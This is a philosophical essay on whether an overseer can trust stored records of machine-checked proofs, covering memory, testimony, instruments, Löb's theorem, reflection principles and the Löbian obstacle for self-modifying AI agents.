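A reader who relies on the number has to trust five things on Pelc's list: the axioms, the rules of inference, the checking program, the hardware, and the honesty of the assistant, who could have typed in a false certificate. The list leaves out the archive, which has to keep each number with the right theorem for as long as anyone uses it. The archive is like a memory, the assistant is like a witness, and the program and its hardware are like a measuring instrument. Philosophers have separate accounts of how people know things from memory, from witnesses and from instruments, and the overseer's position differs under each.

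### Memory and forgotten evidence

Burge (1993), in *Content Preservation*, starts from Descartes, who admitted that long deductions are more prone to error than direct insight but thought that whatever follows from evident mathematical premises is certain. Burge leaves certainty aside and agrees that such knowledge is a priori. On his account, a long deduction depends on purely preservative memory, which carries each proposition forward together with its warrant, meaning whatever gives a person the right to believe it. He later likened a computer to this kind of memory. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes purely preservative memory from remembering an event one lived through and from simply recalling a fact.

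Preservative memory adds no warrant of its own. Graham (2018) explains in *Testimony and the Scope of the Apriori* that a belief preserved in memory keeps the kind of warrant it began with, whether a priori or empirical. According to *Is verbal communication a purely preservative process?* (1998), Burge even held that the reliability of memory contributes nothing to the justification of the beliefs it preserves.

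If a store works like this, an overseer knows a stored result when someone had good grounds for it when it was stored, the entry still expresses the same proposition, and there is no reason to doubt it. The word "accepted" in a log could then justify trusting the result as well as the check itself does, and the overseer wouldn't need statistics about disk failures.

People often keep a belief after forgetting their evidence for it. Senor (2007), in *Preserving Preservationism*, gives the example of believing that Abraham Lincoln was killed in Ford's Theater long after forgetting which teacher or book said so. The belief still seems justified, but it is hard to say what justifies it. Gilbert Harman and Alvin Goldman were among the philosophers who raised this problem, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Memory* sets out two main answers. Some philosophers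 say that the belief is justified because a reliable process formed or preserved it. Others say that seeming to remember something is itself evidence for it.

Goldman gives the example of a woman who read about the health benefits of broccoli in a serious newspaper and has forgotten where she read it. Her present state of mind could be exactly the same if she had read it in a gossip paper. The source makes no difference to whether her belief is justified if seeming to remember is what justifies it, but it makes a large difference if the belief's history counts.

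Stores of results also lose evidence, sometimes on purpose. The team that formalized the empty-hexagon problem kept the checker's verdicts but none of the certificates. Two entries can both read "accepted" even if one came from a sound check and the other from a guess. If justification depends on an entry's history, a person who reads the first and a person who reads the second differ in justification but can't tell. If it doesn't, both are justified, though at most one of them knows that the result is true.

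*Testimony, Memory and the Limits of the A Priori* (1997), by David Christensen and Hilary Kornblith, presents a harder version of the problem. Annie remembers Pythagoras's theorem but not how she learned it. She may have followed a proof, taken a teacher's word for it, or heard it from another student after considering whether he was lying. If beliefs kept by memory are always a priori, then so is Annie's belief that she lives in Hinesburg, which she holds in the same way. If they never are, long proofs lose their a priori status, because people rely on memory to get through them. If it depends on how Annie learned the theorem, two people with identical minds today can differ in whether their belief is a priori, because one of them did the proof twenty years ago. Burge takes this last option. Christensen and Kornblith find it unattractive, but concede that it may suit people who already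 think justification can depend on facts outside the mind. A store of results can avoid Annie's problem by recording how each entry was obtained, although that record must then be trusted too.

Christensen and Kornblith also object that human memory doesn't merely preserve information. Psychologists have found that people's other beliefs affect how they take in, keep and retrieve a memory. A computer file is closer to what Burge described, since it normally comes back exactly as it went in. But people repair stored records. If an administrator fills a gap in a log with "accepted" because the entries on either side read "accepted", the new entry is only as reliable as those entries and the administrator's inference from them. Christensen and Kornblith describe a similar case, in which Sam remembers that the Vikings reached America before Columbus only because this fits with a crackpot book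 about Vikings that he believes. They judge that his belief is now unjustified, although he originally had good reasons for it.

### Lackey's objection

On Burge's account, a result can't gain warrant merely by being stored. Jennifer Lackey denies the corresponding claim about memory in *Memory as a generative epistemic source* (2005). In one of her examples, Nora's college friends have convinced her, without good reason, that atheists are unreliable. Calvin, an atheist and an excellent source, tells her that Hitler was raised a Christian. He catches her off guard and she believes him, although her opinion of atheists should have stopped her. Years later she has forgotten that opinion but still believes what Calvin told her. Lackey holds that Nora didn't know it at first but knows it now, with no new evidence.

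In Lackey's other example, Arthur's aunt correctly tells him that the mayor takes bribes. The local media deny it everywhere to protect the mayor, but Arthur never follows the news. Lackey thinks that Arthur doesn't know about the bribes while the denials are current, because he ought to have seen them, and that he comes to know once the cover-up is exposed.

Senor replies that a forgotten defeater can go on undermining a belief, just as forgotten evidence can go on supporting one. He compares Arthur to a man who buys a car and dodges the sales tax. If the government later repeals the tax, the purchase doesn't become legitimate. Senor adds that even if Lackey is right about Nora and Arthur, she hasn't shown that memory produces justification, because an obstacle has gone away but the support for Nora's belief still comes from Calvin. Lackey has defended her view in *Why memory really is a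 generative epistemic source*. In *Prospects for epistemic generationism about memory*, Tooming and Miyazono set demanding conditions for memory to count as a source of justification, but argue that some cases meet them.

Lackey's view of Nora's case seems harder to defend when applied to stored results. Suppose every record produced by checker version 1.2 carries a warning about that version, and a clean-up script deletes all the warnings. The records now look better, but it would be absurd if the deletion gave overseers knowledge they lacked the day before. Lackey could reply that Nora's opinion of atheists was unfounded, so forgetting it did no harm, whereas the warning may have been sound. That distinction is fair, but someone reading the cleaned-up store can't tell whether a deleted warning was sound or unfounded.

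Arthur's case is more convincing. Suppose the developers of version 1.2 wrongly announce a serious fault and withdraw the announcement a month later. An overseer who missed both notices and relied on the record throughout seems to be in a better position to trust it after the withdrawal than before, even though nothing in the store has changed.

### Whose memory is a shared store?

The most serious problem with treating a stored result as a memory is that the person relying on it may not have produced it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Burge argued that people can rely on an earlier step without acquiring its warrant again only if memory marks the step as their own. A mathematician who proved a lemma on Monday can therefore use it on Friday, but a manager who finds someone else's "accepted" in a log never had a warrant for memory to preserve.

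In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that a person's memory can include things outside the head. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes addresses in a notebook that he always carries and trusts without hesitation, and they count its entries among his beliefs. Otto consciously accepted each entry when he wrote it down, so a proof library may work like his notebook for the people who wrote its proofs. For everyone else, it is more like a stranger's notebook. The library could still be the memory of a group, if groups can know things.

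### Testimony

Burge thought that words carry content from one mind to another much as memory carries it from one time to another. He held that people have a default right to accept what somebody presents as true, a claim he called the Acceptance Principle. For some years he also held that a speaker's a priori knowledge could become the hearer's a priori knowledge.

Graham reports that Burge had given up this further claim by 2011, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why. Burge had reasoned that the warrant didn't rest on perception, because hearers sometimes keep it even if they misperceive the words. He later decided that it survives such errors only because of a massive presumption that perception is reliable. On this later view, someone who learns a theorem by reading another person's words has a warrant that is at least slightly empirical. This seems to undercut the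 a priori entitlement that Burge granted in 1998 to readers of a computer's printout, although the default right to believe remains.

Philosophers have long disputed whether hearers need independent reasons to trust a speaker. David Hume thought that testimony deserves only as much trust as experience supports, while Thomas Reid thought that people should trust it unless they have a reason not to. Reid's followers can point out that children learn from adults long before they could collect evidence about anyone's honesty. Hume's followers can reply that people have good reason to doubt some speakers, such as used-car salesmen. If Hume is right, an overseer has to know something about who writes the entries in the store and how often they have been correct, but if Reid is right, the overseer may accept an entry unless something seems wrong. A manager protecting a payroll server can often avoid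 the dispute, since a phone call to the security team might provide independent reasons.

In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), John Hardwig argued that if A has good reasons to believe that B has good reasons for a claim, then A has good reasons to believe the claim, even if A could never understand B's reasons. One of his examples is a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done all the work alone. He concluded that deferring to an expert is sometimes more rational than thinking for oneself.

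Hardwig's principle applies to a stored result if a logician has worked through the proof, because the logician is then B. But nobody reads the proofs in Philipp's system, so an engineer who reports that a proof passed has the same reason to believe the theorem as the overseer, which is that the checker accepted it. The chain of testimony ends at a machine, and the testimony model has no obvious way to deal with that.

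A stored result such as "Unsatisfiable, accepted by checker version 1.2 on 3 March" is worded like testimony, but nobody has vouched for it. Richard Moran (2005) argued in *Getting Told and Being Believed* that speakers who tell somebody something offer their own assurance that it is true and take responsibility for it, which a checker can't do. Burge requires less. His argument for the Acceptance Principle goes from words to a thought behind them, from the thought to a rational source, and from a rational source to truth. The thought behind the word "accepted" is the programmer's. The programmer decided years ago that the word should appear whenever a check succeeds, and may have vouched for the program, but has never heard of these clauses.

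Christensen and Kornblith doubt that the difference between speakers and devices matters much for justification. In their example, Ben can learn that it is three o'clock from Mary or from a clock. Either way, he perceives a conventional sign and forms a belief without first reasoning about whether the sign is reliable. They can find no difference in what his senses contribute, and conclude that knowledge from testimony is as empirical as knowledge from clocks. If they are right, an overseer can treat the log line as an instrument reading with little loss of justification.

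### Instruments and track records

People know the temperature from a thermometer when the temperature causes the reading and the thermometer is accurate in the current conditions. Philosophers disagree about whether the user also needs evidence of its accuracy, but it is easy to test the thermometer in ice water or compare it with another one. A proof checker used as an instrument measures whether a list of steps is a valid proof. Its users need it to have a track record, but they don't need to settle whether it can make assertions.

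That record is harder to establish than a thermometer's. A tester can check the verdict on a problem as small as the four clauses by trying every case, but for a large problem the only available comparison may be another checker. Counting known false theorems also underestimates the errors, because a program that accepts an invalid proof of a true statement produces no false theorem.

Suppose testers have confirmed 15,000 acceptances and found no mistakes. If one acceptance in 5,000 were wrong, the chance of finding none would be (1 − 1/5,000)^15,000, or about 5%, so the testers can be fairly confident that the error rate is below one in 5,000. But this assumes that the next proof is effectively a random draw from the same pool as the ones already tested. A similar assumption is safer for a thermometer, because one that is right at 20 and 22 degrees will be nearly right at 21. A checker with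 a fault in one rarely used rule can be right every time until a proof uses that rule, and a search program that tries thousands of routes may well trigger the fault.

The log line is a record of a reading taken on 3 March, not the reading itself. Similarly, a sea temperature in a ship's log from 1890 is reliable only if the thermometer was accurate, the officer wrote the number down correctly, and the page has been preserved. The instrument model covers only the thermometer. An overseer who has only a record also depends on how it was written and stored, so the problems of testimony and memory apply again.

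### Easwaran's transferability condition

Mathematicians try to avoid depending on one another in this way. In *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability*, Kenny Easwaran (2009) proposed that they require proofs to be transferable, meaning that a relevant expert could become convinced of the conclusion just by considering the steps, without trusting the author. He used this requirement to explain why they don't accept probabilistic proofs such as Rabin's. These proofs aren't transferable because, as Pollack had said, readers have to trust whoever tossed the coins.

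The three-line refutation of the four clauses is transferable in Easwaran's sense. A refutation with a billion lines isn't, because no expert could consider all the steps. It does satisfy a modified condition, which is that anyone with a sound checker can become convinced by running the checker on the file, without trusting the author, the solver or the store. They still have to trust the checker as an instrument, but they can choose which one to use or write their own. A record of a check doesn't satisfy even the modified condition, because it is only a sentence about an event, and a reader can't tell from the sentence whether the event took place.

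Christensen and Kornblith's argument against Burge uses a test that shows the difference. Someone who has followed a geometrical proof with the help of a diagram loses no justification on learning that the diagram was a hallucination. But if Ben believes that there is a stop sign on the corner because Mary told him, he loses his justification when he learns that he hallucinated the conversation. Similarly, a person who has worked through lines 5 to 7 still has a proof even if the file they seemed to read never existed, but the manager has no justification if the log line never existed. A person who has run a checker on a billion-line certificate is in between, because their justification doesn't depend on who wrote the file but does depend on the run having really happened.

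### A true record from a broken script

Suppose a company's nightly script writes "unsatisfiable, accepted" whether or not the checker finishes. Last night the checker did finish, and it accepted a valid proof. The manager reads the line and believes it.

The manager is right only by accident, whether we treat the stored line as an instrument reading, testimony or memory. As an instrument, the script is like a stopped clock that happens to show the right time. As a witness, it is unreliable even on the nights when it is right. The memory model fails too. There was a sound check last night, but the line isn't there because of that check, so the store hasn't preserved it.

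The models do lead to different repairs. An engineer who treats the system as an instrument will give it an invalid proof to see whether the script still writes "accepted". One who treats the stored result as testimony will ask the night operator what was on the screen, and one who treats it as memory will look for the checker's original output. If the certificate has survived, the manager can have someone re-check it and deal with the script later.

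### One genuine record among forgeries

Suppose the checker and the script work and the manager's record is genuine, but 900 of the 1,000 records in the store are forgeries that look just like it. In a similar case that Goldman discussed in 1976, a man driving through countryside full of fake barn fronts happens to look at the one real barn. Many philosophers deny that he knows he is looking at a barn. Others think he does know, because his eyesight is good and the barn is real.

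The manager's trust is easiest to justify on the memory model, because this entry has an unbroken history going back to a sound check, and the forging of other entries hasn't altered it. On the instrument model, the answer depends on what counts as the instrument. The reading is fine if the instrument is the checker, but if it is the whole store, only one record in ten reports a real check. On the testimony model, the manager is like someone who has met an honest witness in a town where most people lie. Reid would let the manager believe the witness until the manager learned about the liars. Hume would ask what experience the manager had of the town, and the manager might have had none.

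Denying knowledge seems more natural for the manager than for the driver, because the driver sees the barn itself, while the manager sees only a line of text that a forger can copy perfectly. Once the manager hears about the forgeries, the disagreement hardly matters, because a record picked at random has a one in ten chance of being genuine and looking at it doesn't improve those odds.

The number of forgeries matters much less with certificates, because somebody who needs one result can run a checker on that certificate and ignore the other 999. But to an overseer who doesn't run the checker, a forged certificate looks as convincing as a forged record, since each is only a file with the right name.

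### The certificate that nobody re-checked

Finally, suppose someone runs a checker once on their own certificate and then publishes the file. Anyone could re-check it in an afternoon, but after five years nobody has done so, and everyone wrongly assumes that it has been re-checked.

On the memory model, the result has whatever warrant the author's check gave it, and storing it on a server for five years has added none. On the instrument model, there has been only one reading. The other readers could affect the warrant only on the testimony model, but none of them has reported anything, and their silence may or may not be evidence.

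Pelc has a thought experiment that bears on this. He imagines a bet that pays a mathematician $10,000 unless somebody shows a given theorem to be false within a year, in which case the mathematician pays the same amount. He would refuse the bet on a complicated result in graph theory from an obscure conference in 1970, because perhaps nobody but its author has ever read the proof carefully. He would take it on the Riemann mapping theorem, a famous result in complex analysis, although he has never seen a proof of that either, because he is sure that many people have checked and used it. Both proofs are in print, so the difference can't be that only one of them is available. (Even the famous theorem had a slow start. Riemann's proof of 1851 relied on assumptions that fail in some cases, and the first correct proof came in 1912.)

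Silence is evidence to the extent that an error would have come to light. Say there is a 2% chance that the certificate is invalid, and let q be the chance that, if it is, somebody has found this out and said so. By Bayes's rule, the chance that the certificate is invalid, given that nobody has complained, is

0.02(1 − q) / (0.98 + 0.02(1 − q)).

This comes to about 0.2% if q is 90%, and stays at 2% if q is zero. A larger readership doesn't guarantee a larger q. If ten readers each have an independent 20% chance of re-checking, there is an 89% chance that at least one does. If a thousand readers each assume that others have re-checked, and each has only a one in ten thousand chance of doing so, that chance is about 10%.

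An available re-check can also justify some trust by deterring fraud. An author who expects readers to run a checker is unlikely to publish a fake. This works even if nobody ever runs one, as long as the author believes that somebody will. But deterrence doesn't prevent honest mistakes, such as an author's reliance on a faulty checker, and it disappears once authors realize that nobody is checking. So the mere possibility of a re-check justifies very little trust, and an overseer who wants to rely on it needs some idea of how many people have actually done one.

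### Can a group know what no member knows?

Hardwig discussed a physics paper and thought that either its authors know the result without having most of the evidence for it, or the group knows it and no individual does. The second option would support the memory model, because a shared store could then preserve the group's own warrant.

A group doesn't seem to know a conclusion merely because its members between them know the premises. Suppose a network engineer knows that the clauses describe the company's network correctly, an operator knows that the checker accepted the refutation, and a logician knows that the checker is sound. Together these facts imply that outsiders can't reach the payroll server. But if the three have never spoken, no employee has drawn that conclusion. The company might even be paying consultants to find out whether outsiders can reach the server, so it would be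 strange to say that it already knows.

Alexander Bird (2010), in *Social Knowing*, defends group knowledge with a case closer to a store of results. A scientist, Dr N., publishes a discovery and dies, and the few people who read the paper die or forget it. Years later, another researcher needs the result, searches the indexes and finds it. Bird holds that the scientific community knew the result all along, because it remained accessible to anyone who needed it.

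Accessibility needs some limits, though. A short program can print every possible string of symbols in order of length, and it will eventually print a formal proof of every provable theorem. Someone who owned the program wouldn't know all those theorems as a result. Dr N.'s paper is different because Dr N. once knew the result and referees had approved it, so there was some knowledge for the journal to preserve. A certificate that its author checked once is in a similar but weaker position. A certificate that a solver wrote straight to disk and that nobody has ever checked is closer to the program's output, even if every line is valid.

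Bird's case also depends on the indexes. Dr N.'s result is accessible because a researcher who has never heard of it can find it and understand what it claims. A company knows in this sense that its payroll server is safe only if someone can find the right certificate when the manager asks, run a checker on it, and say which version of the network the clauses describe.

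## The logical gap between having a proof and having a record of one

Suppose the checker was sound, the script worked, and nobody forged the line in the manager's record. The manager then knows that a formal proof of the result exists. To conclude from this that the result itself holds, the manager needs an assumption that somebody who rechecks the certificate does not need.

Let T be a formal system that contains basic arithmetic, and let P be a statement in its language. In 1931, Kurt Gödel showed how to number every statement and every list of statements, so that claims about proofs become claims about numbers. T can therefore express both "d is a proof of P in T", for a particular list d, and "T proves P", which means that some such list exists.

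Somebody who has d can replay it by copying its lines into T one at a time, ending with P. T can also prove the conditional "if d is a proof of P, then P" for each d and P. Łełyk and Nicolai (2023), in *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting*, call this the small reflection principle. If d is a proof of P, then T proves P, and the conditional follows. If d isn't a proof of P, T can prove that it isn't by checking d line by line, and the conditional follows because its first half is false.

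Someone who has only the record knows "T proves P". To conclude P, they also need "if T proves P, then P", which is an instance of the reflection principle for T. The argument about d doesn't carry over because there are infinitely many lists, so if P has no proof, nobody can show that by checking them all.

Replaying the proof d also relies on T's axioms, but only those d uses, and the person replaying it can see which they are. The reflection principle for T covers every axiom, because the missing proof could have used any of them. If the record lists the axioms used, the reader has to assume much less.

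### Löb's theorem

T can supply the missing conditional itself only where the conditional is redundant. Martin Löb proved in 1955 that T proves "if T proves P, then P" only if T already proves P. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) illustrates this with the Riemann hypothesis. If T could prove "if the Riemann hypothesis has a proof, then it is true", T would also prove the hypothesis, even if the hypothesis is false.

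Write □A for the arithmetical statement "T proves A". The proof uses three facts about any reasonable T:

- (a) If T proves A, then T proves □A.
- (b) T proves that if □(A → B) and □A, then □B.
- (c) T proves that if □A, then □□A.

It also uses Gödel's method for building statements that refer to themselves. For any P, this method gives a statement L that T proves equivalent to □L → P. Now assume that T proves □P → P.

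1. T proves L → (□L → P), by the choice of L.
2. T proves □(L → (□L → P)), by (a).
3. T proves □L → □(□L → P), by (b).
4. T proves □L → (□□L → □P), by (b) again.
5. T proves □L → □□L, by (c).
6. T proves □L → □P, from lines 4 and 5.
7. T proves □L → P, from line 6 and the assumption.
8. T proves L, because L is equivalent to line 7.
9. T proves □L, by (a).
10. T proves P, from lines 7 and 9.

Only line 7 uses the assumption. The steps also show how to turn any T-proof of the conditional into a T-proof of P, so proving the conditional is never a way to avoid searching for a proof of P. Adding the record to T as an axiom doesn't help either. If T together with "T proves P" implied P, then T would prove the conditional, and so would prove P without the record.

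A record that gives the length of the proof is better in principle, because T can prove "if P has a proof of at most a million symbols, then P" by checking all of the finitely many lists of up to a million symbols. But this search would be far longer than the proof itself. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* proves a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, which also restricts attempts to replace the search with one short argument that covers every length limit.

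### Gödel's second theorem

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, from 1931, is the case of Löb's theorem in which P is "0 = 1". T is consistent if it doesn't prove 0 = 1. Because T refutes 0 = 1, it proves that "T does not prove 0 = 1" is equivalent to "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". If T proved its own consistency, it would also prove the second statement, and by Löb's theorem it would prove 0 = 1. So no consistent T proves its own consistency.

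Löb's theorem also follows from Gödel's. Suppose T proves "if T proves P, then P", and add "not P" to T as an axiom. The enlarged system proves that T doesn't prove P, which is equivalent to proving its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, it must then be inconsistent. So "not P" contradicts T, which means T proves P.

A consistent formal system can imply that a proof exists when there is none. Gödel showed that Peano arithmetic, the standard set of axioms for whole numbers, can't prove its own consistency if it is consistent. Adding the axiom "Peano arithmetic proves 0 = 1" therefore produces no contradiction, even though no such proof exists.

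Neither theorem gives any reason to doubt a particular record. Löb's theorem limits what T can prove about itself, but it does not make the conditional "if T proves P, then P" false or even unlikely. If the manager's record is genuine, T proves P and therefore also proves the conditional for that P, although the manager doesn't have the proof. A proof in T that T is reliable would be poor evidence anyway, since an inconsistent system proves everything, including its own consistency. People need other grounds for trusting a system, such as an understanding of its axioms or long experience of using it.

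### When consistency is enough

Overseers often need much less than the full reflection principle. Many useful results have the form "every number has property F", where a computer can check in a finite time whether any given number has F. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is an example. For results of this kind the record-holder only has to assume that T is consistent. The derivation is short:

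1. Suppose T proves "every number has F", but some number k lacks F.
2. A finite calculation shows that k lacks F. T contains enough arithmetic to reproduce the calculation, so T proves "k lacks F".
3. T also proves "k has F", as an instance of the general statement.
4. T is therefore inconsistent. So if T is consistent, there is no such k, and every number has F.

T can carry out this reasoning itself, so T plus the statement that T is consistent proves reflection for every P of this form. No weaker assumption is enough, because "0 = 1" trivially has this form, and reflection for "0 = 1" is equivalent to the consistency of T. Łełyk and Nicolai state the equivalence between consistency and this kind of reflection for a very weak system of arithmetic.

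Fermat's last theorem has this form, since four whole numbers can be coded as a single number and anyone can work out whether they satisfy the equation. The four-colour theorem, stated for finite maps, also has this form because a computer can try every colouring of a given map. The manager's claim that no combination of true and false satisfies the clauses is simpler, because it covers only finitely many combinations.

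The derivation also indicates how large a contradiction would be, since it consists of the stored proof plus the calculation about k. For the manager, k would be a set of values that satisfies all the clauses, and substituting the values takes little work. If the record were genuine but the clauses were satisfiable, T would contain a contradiction hardly longer than the missing proof. The manager therefore only needs T to be free of contradictions short enough for a computer to write out. *In Defense of the Implicit Commitment Thesis* (Brauer, 2022) discusses "almost-consistent" theories, in which every contradiction is infeasibly long, and notes that feasible reasoning in them may even be perfectly reliable.

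A consistent system can still prove false claims that something exists or that a process always finishes. The odd system above is consistent but proves the false claim that some number codes a proof of 0 = 1 in Peano arithmetic. "The server eventually answers every request" means that for every request there is a time when the answer arrives. If the server never answers some request, there may be no finite calculation that reveals this. An engineer relying on a record of that result therefore needs T to be right about more than checkable properties of individual numbers.

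### Does accepting a system commit one to reflection?

Most people who accept a system's axioms also believe that whatever it proves is true. Some logicians think the second belief is implicit in the first. *Incompleteness, Reflection, and Implicit Commitment* (Halbach 2026) quotes Solomon Feferman's 1991 description of larger and larger systems "whose acceptability is implicit in acceptance of the starting theory". Each system adds a reflection principle for the one before it. Alan Turing had studied such series in 1939. No system in such a series proves its own reflection principle, because Löb's theorem applies at every stage.

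Walter Dean used the name "implicit commitment thesis" for the general idea that anyone who accepts the axioms of a mathematical theory is thereby committed to further statements that the theory can express but not prove. If the thesis is right, an overseer who accepts T can move from the record to the result without assuming anything new. If it is wrong, that step requires an extra assumption, which the overseer should be able to defend.

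The obvious defence is that the axioms are true and the rules lead only from truths to truths, so every line of every proof is true. T can't define truth for its own language, so this argument uses a concept and some axioms that T doesn't have. Brauer points out that this makes the commitment explicit, since it comes from accepting T together with a theory of truth.

Brauer gives an argument that does not use the notion of truth. Brauer calls a claim mathematically certain if there are no mathematical grounds for doubting it. If someone certain of T's axioms had grounds to doubt "if T proves P, then P", there would have to be a mathematically plausible situation in which the axioms prove P but P fails. The axioms would hold in that situation, because they are certain and so fail in no plausible situation. But Brauer takes it as obvious that there is no plausible situation in which the axioms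 hold and something they prove fails, so the doubt has no grounds.

The step that Brauer calls obvious can't be carried out within T, so a critic can say that the argument assumes reflection as a premise. Brauer replies that the argument describes how reasons for belief and doubt are related, and that the believer need not be able to state those relations. This seems a fair account of why reflection for a simple theory is so hard to doubt. Brauer's example is Robinson arithmetic, which has only the most basic axioms about addition, multiplication and order. Brauer doubts that the argument extends to theories with much weaker support, and the foundations of a modern proof assistant are logically far stronger than Robinson arithmetic and easier to question.

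Łełyk and Nicolai derive a commitment to reflection from two assumptions that look harmless. The first is that if there is a simple, provably correct way to turn every proof in one theory into a proof in another, then the second theory carries all the commitments of the first. The second is that if a very weak theory can show that F(0), F(1), F(2) and so on are all axioms of a theory T, then accepting T commits one to "every number has F". They add to T the axiom "if d is a proof of F(n) in T, then F(n)" for every d and n. T already proves each of these axioms, by the small reflection principle, so by the first assumption they bring no new commitments. But by the second assumption, the enlarged theory commits one to the general statement that for every n, if T proves F(n), then F(n). Logicians call this uniform reflection, and it is stronger than the principle for single statements. The derivation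 moves from "each certificate can be replayed" to "any record can be trusted". Someone who thinks these are different commitments will reject the second assumption.

Dean rejects the thesis because some views of mathematics justify one theory and nothing stronger. William Tait, for example, identified finitary mathematics, which avoids reasoning about completed infinite collections, with what a system called Primitive Recursive Arithmetic can prove. Daniel Isaacson gave Peano arithmetic a similar status. Colclough (2024) says the thesis can't be true if such positions are rationally permissible. For stored results, Dean's objection implies, oddly but coherently, that a finitist of Tait's kind could replay any certificate in the system but couldn't use a bare record, since even the system's consistency goes beyond what finitism supports.

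Brauer replies that Tait's finitist cannot recognize a description of the whole system as describing what they accept, so the thesis, as Brauer states it, does not apply to them. Brauer concedes that Isaacson's view refutes the thesis in full generality, but maintains that a slightly weaker version survives and is all that an account of human knowledge needs.

*The Implicit Commitment for Arithmetical Theories* reports a complaint by Leon Horsten and Graham Leigh that philosophers of mathematics had done little to analyse our warrant for reflection principles. Horsten and Leigh answer that people are entitled to reflection for the theories they accept, without having to prove or otherwise justify it. In Horsten's later version, anyone who does mathematics in a theory presupposes that the theory is consistent, and has a default right to the presuppositions of a reasonable project. Brauer traces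 this notion to Crispin Wright and to Burge, who also defended the default right to trust a computer. Entitlement applies to more theories than Brauer's argument does, but it gives weaker support, since philosophers generally take an entitlement to be less than a justification.

Halbach says he would not accept Horsten's argument in a logic exam in place of a proof that the system is sound. He notes that people have made bad mistakes even in formulating systems of logic. Given such mistakes, a default entitlement is more plausible for Peano arithmetic, which mathematicians have used for over a century, than for the rules of a proof assistant released last year.

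Halbach also describes systems that seem reasonable but lead to inconsistency under reflection, which means adding the principle that everything a system proves is true. One of them adds a notion of truth to Peano arithmetic. This notion obeys the usual rules for "not", "and" and "every", and the system proves no new statements about numbers. If we apply reflection to it and then to each enlarged system in turn, every finite stage proves only true statements about numbers, but the system that combines all these stages becomes inconsistent with one more round. Another system, with an infinite series of truth predicates, proves only true statements about numbers but becomes inconsistent after a single round of uniform reflection. Halbach leaves open whether these systems count as reasonable. He suspects that "implicit commitment is a delusion" and that people quietly assume a theory of truth,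 piece together an informal soundness proof, and then forget the assumption.

Halbach's examples are little problem for an overseer with a record of a proof of Fermat's last theorem, who needs only the system's consistency. But they do count against taking reflection for granted just because a system seems reasonable, and his diagnosis suggests that writing reflection down as an extra assumption is a useful habit.

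### Reasoners that rely on their own stored results

People can add a reflection principle to their beliefs, but a machine that acts only on what it can prove in T cannot. If such a machine proves P and then deletes the proof to save space, it has only the statement "T proves P" and can't use P unless it finds the proof again.

In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied a forward-looking version of this problem, which they called the Löbian obstacle. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the announcement of their draft paper, describes AI agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, in a repeating pattern like tiles. An agent might want to build a successor that acts only after proving in T that the action is safe. The agent would like to prove in T that the successor will always act safely. It knows that a T-proof of "this action is safe" will precede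 every action. But to conclude that the action is safe, it needs reflection for T, which T can't provide.

The agent could avoid reflection by working through each proof itself, but that would defeat the purpose of a more capable successor. *Vingean Reflection*, a 2015 report by Fallenstein and Soares for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), starts from the premise that an agent able to predict its successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor. An agent with a smarter successor therefore has to reason about those actions abstractly. In the terms used here, it has to rely on records of proofs that it will never see.

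One partial solution uses a descending chain of systems. Let T₁ be T plus reflection for T, let T₂ be T₁ plus reflection for T₁, and so on up to T₁₀. An agent that reasons in T₁₀ can trust a successor that reasons in T₉, which can trust one that reasons in T₈. After ten steps the last agent has only T and can't approve a successor as strong as itself. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) summarizes Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's result as showing that each agent can prove the next agent's theory consistent only if that theory is weaker than its own. *a simple model of the loebstacle* attributes a descending chain to the Vingean reflection paper, and explores agents that all use the same system and have to find special shortcuts to trust one another.

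The chain runs the other way for a reasoner that only wants to use old records. It can move from T to T₁ and accept everything it recorded under T, then move to T₂ and accept what it recorded under T₁. Its system never gets weaker, but each move adds an assumption that nobody has proved in the previous system. A library of stored results is in this easier position because its users rely on earlier proofs and don't have to approve later ones in advance.

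In *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) implemented a principle of the form "if P is provable, then P" in the proof assistant HOL4. They did this by constructing a model of HOL, the assistant's logic, inside HOL itself. To do so, they had to assume the existence of a large cardinal, an infinite set so big that the usual axioms of set theory can't prove that it exists. Anyone who uses their principle to turn a record of a proof into a theorem therefore relies on that assumption too.

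Other researchers have replaced proof with probability. Paul Christiano proposed a probabilistic approach, which *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* presents as a new way to approach the problem. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents who reason probabilistically. They add that he didn't show such agents would keep their properties from one generation to the next, and they sketch basic results showing this for agents that maximize expected utility.

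Idealized models of knowledge have a similar problem. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) observes that logics of knowledge typically include the axiom that whatever an agent knows is true, and assume that the agent knows this. If the agent can also form self-referential statements and satisfies the analogues of facts (a) to (c), then by Löb's argument it knows every statement. No real reasoner does, so at least one of these conditions must be dropped. The easiest to drop is probably the agent's certainty that its own knowledge is never mistaken, since few people would claim such certainty for themselves.

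Fallenstein and Soares do not expect real agents to act entirely on formal proofs. Their abstract, as given in MIRI's *New report* (2015), defends proof-based agents as the best formal model then available of how an agent reasons abstractly about a successor. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* adds the more practical point that even an agent that proves everything has to assume some probability that its memory is reliable, so its proofs about the world are no more reliable than statistical calculations. If one stored entry in a thousand is corrupt, a machine that finds "T proves P" in its memory has much more reason to doubt the entry than the step from "T proves P" to P.

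## What a proof checker itself rests on

An overseer who reads "accepted by checker version 1.2" relies on the checker and on the software and machine that ran it. These make up the trusted base, everything that must work correctly for the checker's acceptance to guarantee a valid proof.

### The layers

Even a checker that works perfectly will accept false statements if the axioms contradict each other, because every statement then has a valid proof. The usual safeguard is a proof that the system is consistent if a better-known theory is. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2025) cites an earlier proof of this kind for Lean 3. That proof relies on standard set theory plus some very large infinite sets, and it doesn't apply directly to Lean 4 because the developers changed the rules. Axioms that users add for a particular project are riskier, since far fewer people have examined them.

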